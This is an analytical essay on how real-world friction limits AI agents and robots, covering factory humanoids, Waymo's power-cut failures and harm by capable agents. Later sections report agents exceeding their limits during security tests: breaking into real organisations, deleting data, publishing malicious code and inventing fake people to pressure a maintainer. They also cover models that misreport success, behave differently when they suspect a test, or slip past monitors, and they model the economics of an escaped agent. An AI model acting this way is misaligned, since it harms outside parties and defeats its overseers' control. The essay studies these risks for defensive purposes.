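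Later models do much better. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6, again starting with $500, finished a revised, year-long version with about $8,000 on average. The instructions told it to do whatever it took to maximise its balance. In one run it promised a customer a refund and then chose not to pay, which is nearly the opposite of Claudius's tendency to give money away.

Agents are also being given larger real jobs. Andon Labs opened a boutique in San Francisco in April 2026, and agents that manage shops now make decisions about staff. *An AI Store Manager Helped Fire a Human Worker* (Abdullahi, August 2026) describes an AI manager that recommended dismissing an employee for repeated lateness.

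## What robots show about friction in the physical world

Claudius could order drinks for Anthropic's office shop, but a person had to put them in the refrigerator. A robot doing the whole job would have to deal with the same wrong prices and late deliveries, and also carry the cans without dropping them.

### What a body adds

A program that opens a file gets exactly what was last saved, but a robot reaching for a can has only an estimate of the can's position. Its cameras and joint sensors are slightly inaccurate, and someone may have moved the can since the last picture. If the hand closes a few millimetres to one side, the can slips and falls, and the robot then has to pick it up from the floor.

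Cloth is harder still for robots to handle. *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry*, from Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid (human-shaped) robots, explains that a towel has no fixed shape and no single correct place to grip it. A slight slip of one finger can make it bunch up or fall. Robots in Chinese garment factories have to separate pieces of slippery fabric, using enough force to grip the material but not so much that they distort it, according to People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026).

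Robots also wear out, and unlike copies of a program, two robots of the same model have slightly different cameras and joints. In *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics*, Figure credits self-calibration with letting a skill move smoothly from one robot to another.

Trying again is harder in the physical world. A robot cannot undo breaking a glass, and it can practise a grip only as fast as its arm can move. At the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest held by the US military's research agency, several humanoids fell over while trying to open doors, cross rubble or get out of a car. Developers can now practise such movements in simulation, where a fall does no damage. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a movement controller that the company trained entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 environments at once. Figure varied the conditions at random so that the controller would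 also work on real robots. Training in simulation is harder for tasks that involve towels and soft packaging, because simulators model them less accurately.

### How often somebody has to help

Suppose a warehouse robot attempts 600 picks an hour and succeeds at 99.5% of them. It fails three times an hour, so a person has to come over every 20 minutes. The table shows how many such robots one person could look after if each visit took five minutes and no two robots needed help at once.

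| Success per pick | Failures per hour | Average time between failures | Robots per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 12 | 5 minutes | 1 |
| 99.5% | 3 | 20 minutes | 4 |
| 99.9% | 0.6 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 20 |
| 99.99% | 0.06 | about 17 hours | 200 |

A warehouse picking robot that succeeds 98% of the time needs one person's full-time supervision, so its owner might as well have that person do the picking. An increase of less than two percentage points lets the same person supervise 200 robots. A robot can therefore look impressive in a short film and still be useless to a warehouse.

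Recovery changes these figures as much as accuracy does. If the robot can pick up nine out of ten dropped items by itself, even at 99.5% accuracy it needs help only once every three hours and 20 minutes. Buyers therefore need to know how many interventions a robot needs per shift, which developers publish much less readily than success rates.

### Humanoids in factories

*F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes an 11-month deployment of Figure's Figure 02 robot at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The robot took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed three on a fixture, where conventional robots welded them. It had to place parts to within 5 millimetres in two seconds. By Figure's account, it worked ten-hour shifts on weekdays, ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded over 90,000 parts for more than 30,000 cars. Assembly Magazine (2025) says two robots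 took part.

Figure aimed for its robots to load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles and to have no interventions in a shift. It published these targets without saying how often the robots met them. The second target is much stricter than the first. At about 30,000 sets of parts in 1,250 hours, a robot would load 240 sets in a ten-hour shift, so one that just met the accuracy target would still load about two sets wrongly per shift. Somebody would have to step in unless the robot noticed and corrected those errors itself.

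The forearm failed most often. Its motors, wiring and electronics share a small space that is hard to keep cool. For its next model, Figure removed a circuit board and the moving cables from the wrist. The company says hardware failures were minimal but gives no number. BMW seems to have been satisfied enough to continue, since eWeek's *BMW's Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (2026) reports that it is expanding its humanoid tests at Spartanburg and Leipzig.

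Later companies do report success rates. Maxam (2026), in *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory*, writes that the success rate of Xiaomi's robots rose from 90.2% in March to 98% in July. The failure rate fell by almost four-fifths, but one attempt in 50 still went wrong.

AGIBOT, a Chinese company, reports much better figures for a simpler job. Its robots load tablets into testing machines at a factory in Nanchang and sort them afterwards. In June 2026 the company broadcast six days of this work. It reported 64,828 tasks in 64 hours with a success rate of 99.99%, which implies about six failures (AGIBOT, 2026). The announcement does not include the criteria for success or how often people helped.

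Another AGIBOT press release about the same factory, carried by AAP, reports a success rate of over 99.9% at up to 310 units an hour. If the rate were exactly 99.9% and errors were independent, a robot working at full speed would have a 50% chance of running for a little over two hours without a failure.

Endurance tests are also becoming longer. In May 2026 Figure had its newer robots sort parcels for 200 hours. Each battery lasts about four hours, according to heise online's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment*, so the run needed roughly 50 battery charges and robots that could take over from one another. In an earlier ten-hour contest, a robot sorted nearly as many parcels as an intern (12,732 compared with 12,924).

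TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* quotes Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, as saying the robots had worked for over 24 hours "without failure". By then they had sorted more than 28,000 parcels. Even at 99.9% accuracy they would have mishandled about 28 of them, so Adcock may have meant only that the line never stopped.

All of these figures come from companies that want to sell robots, and each company chose its own task and definition of success. They are reasonable evidence that humanoids can now repeat a narrow movement for days, but most humanoids are bought for other uses. According to a market report cited in Gasgoo's *AgiBot's Convenience Store Test* (2026), more than 22,000 humanoids were shipped in the first half of 2026. Over 60% went to entertainment, education and data collection, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to logistics.

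### A night in a convenience store

On 2 November 2026 AGIBOT put six robots to work for 24 hours in an open convenience store in Shanghai. They greeted customers, made coffee, served hot food, fetched items, restocked shelves and cleared tables. Visiting inspectors tried to make the work harder by putting obstacles in the robots' way and shaking a container while a robot was trying to take food from it, according to TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026).

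Ren Guanghui, who helps lead AGIBOT's research, told Gasgoo that the tasks interfere with one another in such a small space. A restocking robot may block the order pickup point, and a cleaning robot may block an aisle. One late delivery then delays those behind it. This resembles Clausewitz's battalion, in which any one man can cause a delay.

AGIBOT counted 1,730 completed tasks, including 683 greetings, so the five other robots completed 1,047 tasks between them, or about nine an hour each. Customers set much of that pace, and it is weak evidence of how the robots would cope with a factory's workload.

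Four of the six passed AGIBOT's own assessment, although one of the four occasionally dropped a corn cob. The restocking robot was too slow and rarely started work on its own. When the cleaning robot came across a full rubbish bin during the night, an ordinary problem in a shop, it left its planned route and wandered out of the store. TechSpot adds that the account of 24 hours of continuous work did not specify whether the robots needed charging breaks, repairs or human help.

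Some operators simplify the shop instead. Galbot, another Chinese company, has a humanoid working in a FamilyMart in Beijing. According to Yicai Global's *Embodied AI Firms Push Robots Into Manufacturing and Convenience Stores*, the store was modified and stocks fewer kinds of product than an ordinary branch. This removes friction without improving the robot, but somebody has to pay for the changes at every branch, and customers get less choice.

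### Unfamiliar homes

Nobody can rearrange every home in this way. *π0.5* (2025), a paper from Physical Intelligence, which develops models for controlling robots, calls generalisation a bigger challenge than agility or dexterity. Generalisation here means doing even a simple task correctly in a new place or with new objects. Simulated homes were difficult too. The winning team in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest with 50 simulated household tasks, scored 26% even with credit for partly completed tasks.

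A robot can fail at planning even when it doesn't have to handle objects. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Andon Labs, the company that built the simulated vending business. Language models controlled a small wheeled robot without arms, which had to help deliver butter in an office. The models could look at a map, take photographs, drive, turn and send messages. Each model attempted each of six tasks five times.

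The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 40% of its attempts. Three people who controlled the robot through the same tools averaged 95%, though nobody had told them the tasks or the layout beforehand. A version of Gemini that Google had trained specially for robots scored 27%. Each model made only 30 attempts, so differences of this size between models could easily be luck.

In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.1 failed to find the bag with the butter in it because it tried to get a closer look after already spotting the right bag. It turned 45 degrees to the right, judged that it had gone too far, and turned 90 degrees to the left twice. After these small errors, it had lost track of which way it was facing, so it gave up and headed back to its base.

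The robot also drove down stairs until the researchers told the models that it had wheels. After that the models avoided stairs, but one of them tried to warn people about a staircase. It moved the robot closer to take a photograph, misjudged the distance and drove it over the edge. The model had identified the danger and its plan was sensible, but a small error in movement caused the fall.

Sharrock and colleagues found no single bottleneck, because different models struggled with different things, which fits the idea of friction. However, one task required the robot to notice that a person had left the place marked on the map and to ask where they were. All six models failed it on every attempt, while every human operator succeeded. Such consistent failure suggests a missing ability rather than friction. The models are now more than a year old, so their scores don't show how well current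 models would do.

Robots have done better in more recent trials in real homes, but they are still far from dependable. In September 2026 Figure reported that its robots completed 56% of trials in 30 homes they had not seen before. The tasks included tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that a model trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour completed only 9%, so by Figure's own measurements the right data raised the success rate about sixfold. But at a 56% success rate, a robot that made one bed every day would still leave it unfinished about three times a week.

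### The record of driverless cars

Driverless cars are the best example of robots that have overcome most of the friction in their work. Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, had completed its first million miles with no one at the wheel by early 2023 (Waymo, 2023), and more than 220 million by the end of March 2026.

Over that distance, Waymo (2026) reports 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas, and 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag opened. The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault. A page of Waymo's safety data reports 47 fewer serious crashes, which together with the 94% implies about three such crashes where the company would have expected 50 from human drivers. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from roughly 82% to 99%, but even the low end would be a large improvement.

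Waymo did the analysis itself, although Quartz (2026) notes that the research was peer-reviewed and that Waymo reports its crashes to federal authorities. Quartz also cites analysts who caution that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

The cars also have human help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 remote assistants are on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. When a car's software is uncertain, it sends the assistants a question and can accept or reject the answer. The assistants do not steer the cars or watch them continuously. About half of them work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

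Senator Edward Markey asked seven autonomous vehicle companies about the staff who assist their vehicles remotely, then called for a federal investigation. In its report, his office argues that remote help needs far stricter standards when a car has no one at the wheel than when it has a human backup on board.

Crash rates measure only part of a self-driving car's reliability. A car that stops and waits for advice whenever it is unsure will seldom hit anything, but it may block the road. Nobody could have learned from Waymo's crash statistics what would happen when hundreds of its cars became unsure on the same evening.

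### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But the requests for confirmation created a backlog, and cars waiting for an answer added to the traffic jams. Waymo had adopted the confirmation rule out of caution when its service was young, and had not adapted it to a much larger fleet.

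Waymo (2026) gives a timeline in a filing to California's transport regulator. The first lights failed around noon and caused the cars no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 pm, Waymo began recalling some cars because its own facilities had lost power. Requests rose far above normal around 5 pm, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help to proceed. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to fetch it. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, including ordinary traffic.

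City officials describe the same evening in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). They identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and think they missed many more. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another delayed a public transit vehicle by 41. Firefighters on their way to the electrical substation where the power cut began had to move a Waymo out of the road.

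Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's special hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. Five earlier calls, in June 2025, took 38 minutes in total and brought no effective response. In its comments, the city calls this kind of trouble "operational friction" and asks regulators to make companies plan for it.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, called the episode an "operational management failure" and told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. Each car acted sensibly when it stopped to ask, but too many cars asked at once.

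An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose each of 3,000 cars sends one request for help every two hours, and each request takes an assistant a minute to answer. On average, 25 assistants are busy, so a staff of 70 is more than enough. Now suppose 800 of the cars reach an area where the traffic lights are out and start sending requests every ten minutes. Those cars alone need 80 assistants. The queue grows for as long as the lights are out, and cars at the back of it block the streets for everyone else. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, notes that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, which is hard to resolve for a company that treats every car as independent.

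The human backup had worked because cars normally need help at different times. Waymo's cars all follow the same rules, so one event could leave hundreds of them needing help at once. Copies of a software agent can also fail together when they share a blind spot, but they don't physically block an ambulance as stalled cars can.

Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden rises in such requests and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo director, said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that cars there will no longer need to contact an assistant at dark traffic lights. According to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, Waymo apologised at a hearing before a committee of city supervisors and agreed that it relies too much on emergency workers to move its stalled cars.

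### Which failures robots and software agents share

Robots and software agents both tend to assume that an action worked. In one Butter-Bench task, the robot was supposed to wait until a person confirmed taking the butter. Grok 4 announced that it had delivered the butter and set off for its charging dock six seconds later. Models passed this task in only 10% of attempts, though one of the three human operators failed it too. The company's booking agent made a similar mistake when it relied on the thank-you page.

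Robots and software agents also handle interruptions badly. The cleaning robot's response to a full bin resembles that of an agent that concludes its business has closed when a delivery is late. These failures come from the model that makes the decisions, so better models could reduce them in both settings.

Other failures happen only to agents with bodies. The Figure 02's forearm broke, batteries ran down, and a robot fell off a step because it moved slightly too far. A robot has to continue from wherever it ended up, sometimes with a damaged arm, while a software agent can often restart from a saved copy of its work. Improvements also spread more slowly when they involve hardware. Waymo could send its cars new instructions about power cuts, but Figure put its improved wrist into a new model and is retiring the old one.

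Physical work is not always messier than office work. It is clear whether a tablet is in the testing machine, and a robot can see a dropped can immediately, while an agent that emails a hall manager may hear nothing for days. Physical jobs also differ from one another. AGIBOT reports that its robots succeed more than 99.9% of the time on a movement that takes about 20 seconds, while Figure's robots finish little more than half of their trials in unfamiliar homes. That difference has more to do with how much the surroundings vary and how many steps the robot has to complete without help.

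### What experience costs

Driving is easier to automate than housework in several ways. A car only has to steer, accelerate and brake, on roads with published rules. Waymo maps those roads before it offers rides. Its cars now drive over four million miles a week, so they match that first million miles in less than two days. When a car is unsure, it can usually stop safely and ask a person. A factory offers much the same conditions, with one movement to learn, a fixed layout and staff nearby. In a home, the only person there to help the robot is the owner, who bought it to avoid the work.

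Friction therefore seems to decrease with experience in these settings, as Clausewitz thought it would for officers, and the robots can share what they learn. The Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) reports that AGIBOT took about four months to get its first factory workstation running but only one to two weeks for each later copy. This counts somewhat against Lee's expectation that robots will spread slowly, at least in factories that resemble one another. But every new workstation still takes a week or two, and a different kind of job may take months again.

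General household work would probably take far more data. Yao Maoqing, who runs AGIBOT's robot business, told The Financial Daily that robots might need about 100 million hours of real and simulated data for a breakthrough like ChatGPT's. Xiaomi trained its model on 100,000 hours. If the 15,000 robots AGIBOT had built by June 2026 each recorded ten hours of work a day, they would need 22 months to collect 100 million hours. Yao's number is a guess by someone who sells robots, and simulation or films of people at work could supply part of the data more cheaply.

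Experience also prepares robots mainly for what has already happened. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles before the San Francisco power cut, and they had coped with smaller ones. They still met a problem that appeared only when many cars encountered dark traffic lights at the same time, and it affected ambulance crews and bus passengers, among others.

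## Does friction protect people from harm by capable agents?

Friction delayed an ambulance in San Francisco, but it also makes harmful plans fail. An agent that pursues a harmful goal, or uses harmful means to reach an ordinary one, runs into the same broken tools and unhelpful strangers as an agent booking a hall. How much this protects people depends mainly on how many steps the harm requires and how often the agent can try again.

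### Harms that need many things to go right

Friction protects people most against plans with many dependent steps. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time and cannot repair its errors, it completes a 50-step plan only 0.5% of the time.

Plans that need many people are fragile too, as Elkus argued about AI takeover. Suppose each person the agent approaches has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one person reports it is about 10% if the plan needs two people and 64% if it needs 20.

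Physical supplies limit the number of attempts, because an agent that wastes a shipment of materials has to pay for another and wait for it. Friction is therefore a serious obstacle to a plot that needs factories and a large workforce, as in Lee's argument, and it gives people time to try to stop it.

This protection depends on the agent recovering poorly from its errors, as well as on the length of the plan. If the same agent repaired nine in ten of its errors, its chance of completing the 50 steps would rise to 61%.

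### Harms that an agent can attempt again and again

For many harms, an agent needs to succeed only once in many low-effort attempts. If an agent has a 2% chance of breaking into a computer system on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%.

The attempts may not be independent. If an agent can break into only 2% of systems, 100 attempts on one randomly chosen system give it a 2% chance of success. But 100 attempts on different systems give it an 87% chance of breaking into at least one, so friction protects a particular target better than it protects the public as a whole.

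Detection can change the result completely. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability p, defenders detect each failure with probability d, and detection ends the campaign. Each attempt then succeeds, fails and ends the campaign, or fails unnoticed and leaves the agent free to try again. The chance that a success comes before a detection is:

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

The failures that friction causes protect people only if somebody notices them. If the agent's chance of success on each attempt, p, is 2%, it eventually succeeds 9% of the time when defenders detect 20% of its failures, and 67% of the time when they detect 1%.

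Detection must also end the campaign for good. If the agent, or the person running it, can start again under a new name, ten campaigns that each have a 9% chance of success give about a 62% chance that at least one succeeds.

### A spying campaign with an unreliable agent

In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group was using Claude to spy on about 30 organisations. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in for only a few important decisions in each attack. A small number of the intrusions succeeded.

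Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it claimed to have login details that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, and Anthropic regarded this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Friction therefore limited the harm but did not stop it. Even with only a 10% chance of success against each of 30 targets, the operators would have had a 96% chance of getting into at least one. It is also unclear how many attacks failed because of Claude's errors, since some targets may have had good security. The models in that campaign are more than a year old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current agents.

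Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers malicious operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas of harm. A company can report only the operations it detects, so such reports cannot show how many went unnoticed.

### Tests that reached real systems

Nobody had harmful aims in the next group of cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. A wider search later found a fourth case. In each test, the agent had to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated network. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access.

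Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. A small mistake in setting up a test therefore helped cause all four. In two of them, a further difficulty sent the agent towards a real target:

- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as the fictional one in its exercise. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
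- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, found no way to do so, and then broke into outside systems.

An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real and wrongly decided that it was a replica. It stopped its attack when it discovered the mistake. The stop may have been luck, because the model usually continued the attack when Anthropic replayed the run from earlier points.

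Claude Mythos 5 shows how much friction a persistent agent can overcome. By about its 70th action, it had decided to publish a malicious software package on a public repository. It had trouble registering an account, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. It did not publish the package until around its 1,400th action. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them leaked login details that Mythos 5 used to enter a security company's live database. The repository removed the package within an hour.

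The registration checks delayed Mythos 5 by more than 1,300 actions, which would have given someone watching the run plenty of time to stop it. The delay protected no one because nobody was watching closely enough.

Friction does not excuse the agent's conduct. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the agents kept stating that the internet was simulated. It later concluded that their reasoning was biased and reckless. Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 each result from the run separately, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 clearly acknowledged such signs in only about 1% of its actions.

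Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 tended to carry on with what it was already doing. It stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the task's limits came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. Similar lapses spoil ordinary office work, but here the result was an attack on a stranger's computer.

### A software maintainer who said no

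The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident in July 2026. It had deliberately given agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs.

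In the worst case, Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a real software project and created fake people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but judged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

The need for another person's approval therefore stopped the most serious attempt, as Elkus would expect. But one agent left public offers of help and reusable accounts, which later agents used. Repeated attempts are more dangerous when each one makes the next easier, and the calculation above does not account for this.

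Friction also contributed to the behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the exercise couldn't be solved within its limits. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks make agents more likely to break rules. This can't be the whole explanation, because some agents went beyond the limits even when they had everything they needed.

In October, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) announced a follow-up study of how far the agents' own conduct was to blame for the incident. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report the full study in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They replayed the incident in simulation, with up to 16 added pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, so better information alone would not have prevented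 it. When asked directly, the model usually said that attacking would harm a real person. Even when its notes also contained an explicit order not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples.

### Practical barriers and moral ones

Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 simulated security exercises. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. When a model did not try, they recorded the main reason stated in its written reasoning.

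| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
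| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

These results are the most direct evidence on whether friction keeps people safe. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have perfect scores, but for different reasons. If GPT-5.5 held back because the attack was too difficult, a more capable model with the same inclinations might attempt it. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why rates rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5.

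The low rates of the newer Claude models show that more capable models need not be more dangerous. But these models also suspected more often that their conduct was being tested, so they might behave worse when they don't suspect a test. GPT-6 Astra might also act differently in a real network, because in 89% of its runs its reasoning described the results it was seeing as fabricated. The reasons in the table are only the models' own accounts, and many runs contained a mixture of reasons.

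### Defenders meet friction too

According to Watts, what matters in a contest is which side suffers more friction, and these incidents show defenders suffering a great deal. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the two affected organisations Anthropic had reached had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed the fourth incident. The company found it only after collecting more records to share with METR, and eventually searched about 481 million records.

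AISI first noticed its incident on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, when a general security monitor flagged unusual traffic. Its staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI had no live monitoring of the exercise, and it admits it did not reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models improved.

An agent's mistakes can also mislead monitors. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads agents' reasoning after a run, and it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the repeated statements about a simulation. However, the company's new monitors that can block actions during a run reliably caught such behaviour.

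An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, but the government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". It is unclear from public accounts whether friction limited the agent, but the slow flow of information to officials kept them from responding for months.

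When detection ends a campaign, an attacker must keep every failed attempt from being noticed. This qualifies the claim, often made, that attackers need only one success while defenders must stop every attempt. Which side has the easier job depends largely on d, the share of failed attempts that defenders notice, and the little evidence from these incidents suggests that d can be low.

### Accidents or steady pursuit of a wrong goal

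Friction would affect the danger itself if agents mostly did harm by accident. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models that fail at hard tasks tend to pursue a wrong goal consistently or make a different mistake each time.

They gave each model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's typical answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around the typical one. The paper's main measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error. It is 0 when the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 when the typical answer is right and all of the error comes from scatter.

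Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repair, and questions about AI safety. Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Because longer tasks are usually harder, the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent, although about equally accurate.

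Model size had a mixed effect on consistency. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a step-by-step procedure for finding the lowest point of a simple mathematical surface. Bias fell faster than variance as model size increased, which suggests that the models learned the right aim sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

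They therefore expect future AI systems to sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and to be less likely to pursue a harmful goal consistently. Averaging several answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers, but they note that an agent acting in the world usually cannot undo its actions and try again.

If Hägele and colleagues are right, friction gives some protection against a long plot, because an agent that keeps changing course rarely finishes one. It gives much less protection against accidents that take only a few steps. They also warn that a badly chosen training objective could make bias the main source of error as models improve.

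*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) strongly criticizes the measure itself because it counts all of a model's error as variance whenever the model's most common answer is right. Suppose a model gives the right answer nine times in ten and the same wrong answer the rest of the time. Its score is about 1, although its mistake never changes. If it gave that wrong answer nine times in ten and the right answer otherwise, its score would be about 0.1. The original study adds up variance and error over many questions before dividing, which gives rare mistakes little weight but does not remove the problem.

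This way of counting could hide a shared cause of rare harmful behaviour. In AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 went beyond its limits in nine of 43 runs. Because it stayed within them in most runs, all nine would count as inconsistency, even if the same tendency to put the task first caused every one.

Other critics dispute the conclusions. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the paper and its publicity switch between the technical and ordinary meanings of "incoherence". The complaint has some merit, because Hägele and colleagues wrote in their blog summary that failures become "increasingly dominated by incoherence rather than systematic misalignment", while the paper reports that the effect of model size varies between experiments. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that something unrelated to the models could plausibly explain the results.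 *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main finding but argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

The security incidents fit neither of the study's two pictures well. The setting was accidental, but Mythos 5 then pursued one harmful plan for well over a thousand actions to complete the exercise it had been given. Anthropic found no sign of any goal beyond that. Measuring how answers vary between runs cannot show how persistent an agent is within a run, because an agent could choose a different harmful plan every time and carry out each one steadily.

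### When a dangerous agent could pay its way

In all of these cases, somebody else paid for the agent's computing. An agent that escaped its owner's control would have to earn or steal enough to keep running, and friction could bankrupt it long before anyone caught it.

Suppose each attempt at a fraud costs $10 in computing and brings in $1,000 if it works. The agent needs a success rate above 1% just to cover the cost of the attempts. It also needs accounts and equipment worth $500, which it loses when defenders detect a failure and shut it down. If v is the income from a success, c the cost of an attempt and S the setup cost, its expected profit before a shutdown is:

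(pv − c) / ((1 − p)d) − S

The first part is the average profit per attempt multiplied by the expected number of attempts before detection.

| Success per attempt | Defenders detect 1% of failures | Defenders detect 20% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −$500 | −$500 |
| 2% | $520 | −$449 |
| 4% | $2,625 | −$344 |
| 10% | $9,500 | $0 |

With weak detection, raising the success rate from 2% to 4% makes the agent five times as profitable. It could spend the profit on running more copies of itself, so a small improvement in reliability could turn a failing scheme into a growing one. With strong detection, the agent needs a 10% success rate to break even.

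Friction affects costs as well as the success rate. The spies who used Claude had to pay people to check its claims, and a registration check that takes an agent hundreds of actions uses computing power. Mythos 5 looked for money and found none, which is weak evidence that supporting itself was still hard for an agent that was not built to try.

These calculations do not apply to a government that spies for strategic reasons and can accept a loss, and they leave out legal work. An agent that meets professional standards on about one freelance project in six, as Fable 5 does on the Remote Labor Index, could perhaps earn an income without attracting a fraud department's attention. It would still need a bank account and customers, and getting either often requires proof of identity.

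### Why the protection wears off

A developer might argue that its agent is safe to release because it is too unreliable to carry out a long harmful plan. That argument can be correct at first and wrong a year later. The table shows the agent's chance of completing the 50-step plan at least once.

| Steps the agent gets right | One attempt | 100 undetected attempts | Until detection, with 20% of failures detected | Until detection, with 1% of failures detected |
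|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 40% | 2.5% | 34% |
| 95% | 8% | over 99.9% | 29% | 89% |
| 99% | 61% | almost 100% | 88% | 99% |

An agent that improves from 90% to 99% accuracy per step can complete plans ten times as long. If horizons double every four months, that improvement takes about 14 months. It may take longer on messy work, but a developer would need to show this.

A more reliable agent also makes fewer mistakes for defenders to notice. If an agent is 99% accurate and defenders detect 20% of its failed attempts, it still has an 88% chance of success. Security that relies on noticing failures therefore weakens as it becomes more important, so monitors need to recognise harmful actions that succeed.

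Defenders can deliberately add barriers, such as cutting off internet access, requiring a person to approve risky actions, or making new accounts harder to open. These barriers can stay effective longer than accidental friction because their owners can strengthen them as agents improve. But they also slow honest work, which gives people a reason to remove them. Barriers that rely on volunteers to notice bad code need the most attention, because a capable agent can send far more code than a volunteer can read.

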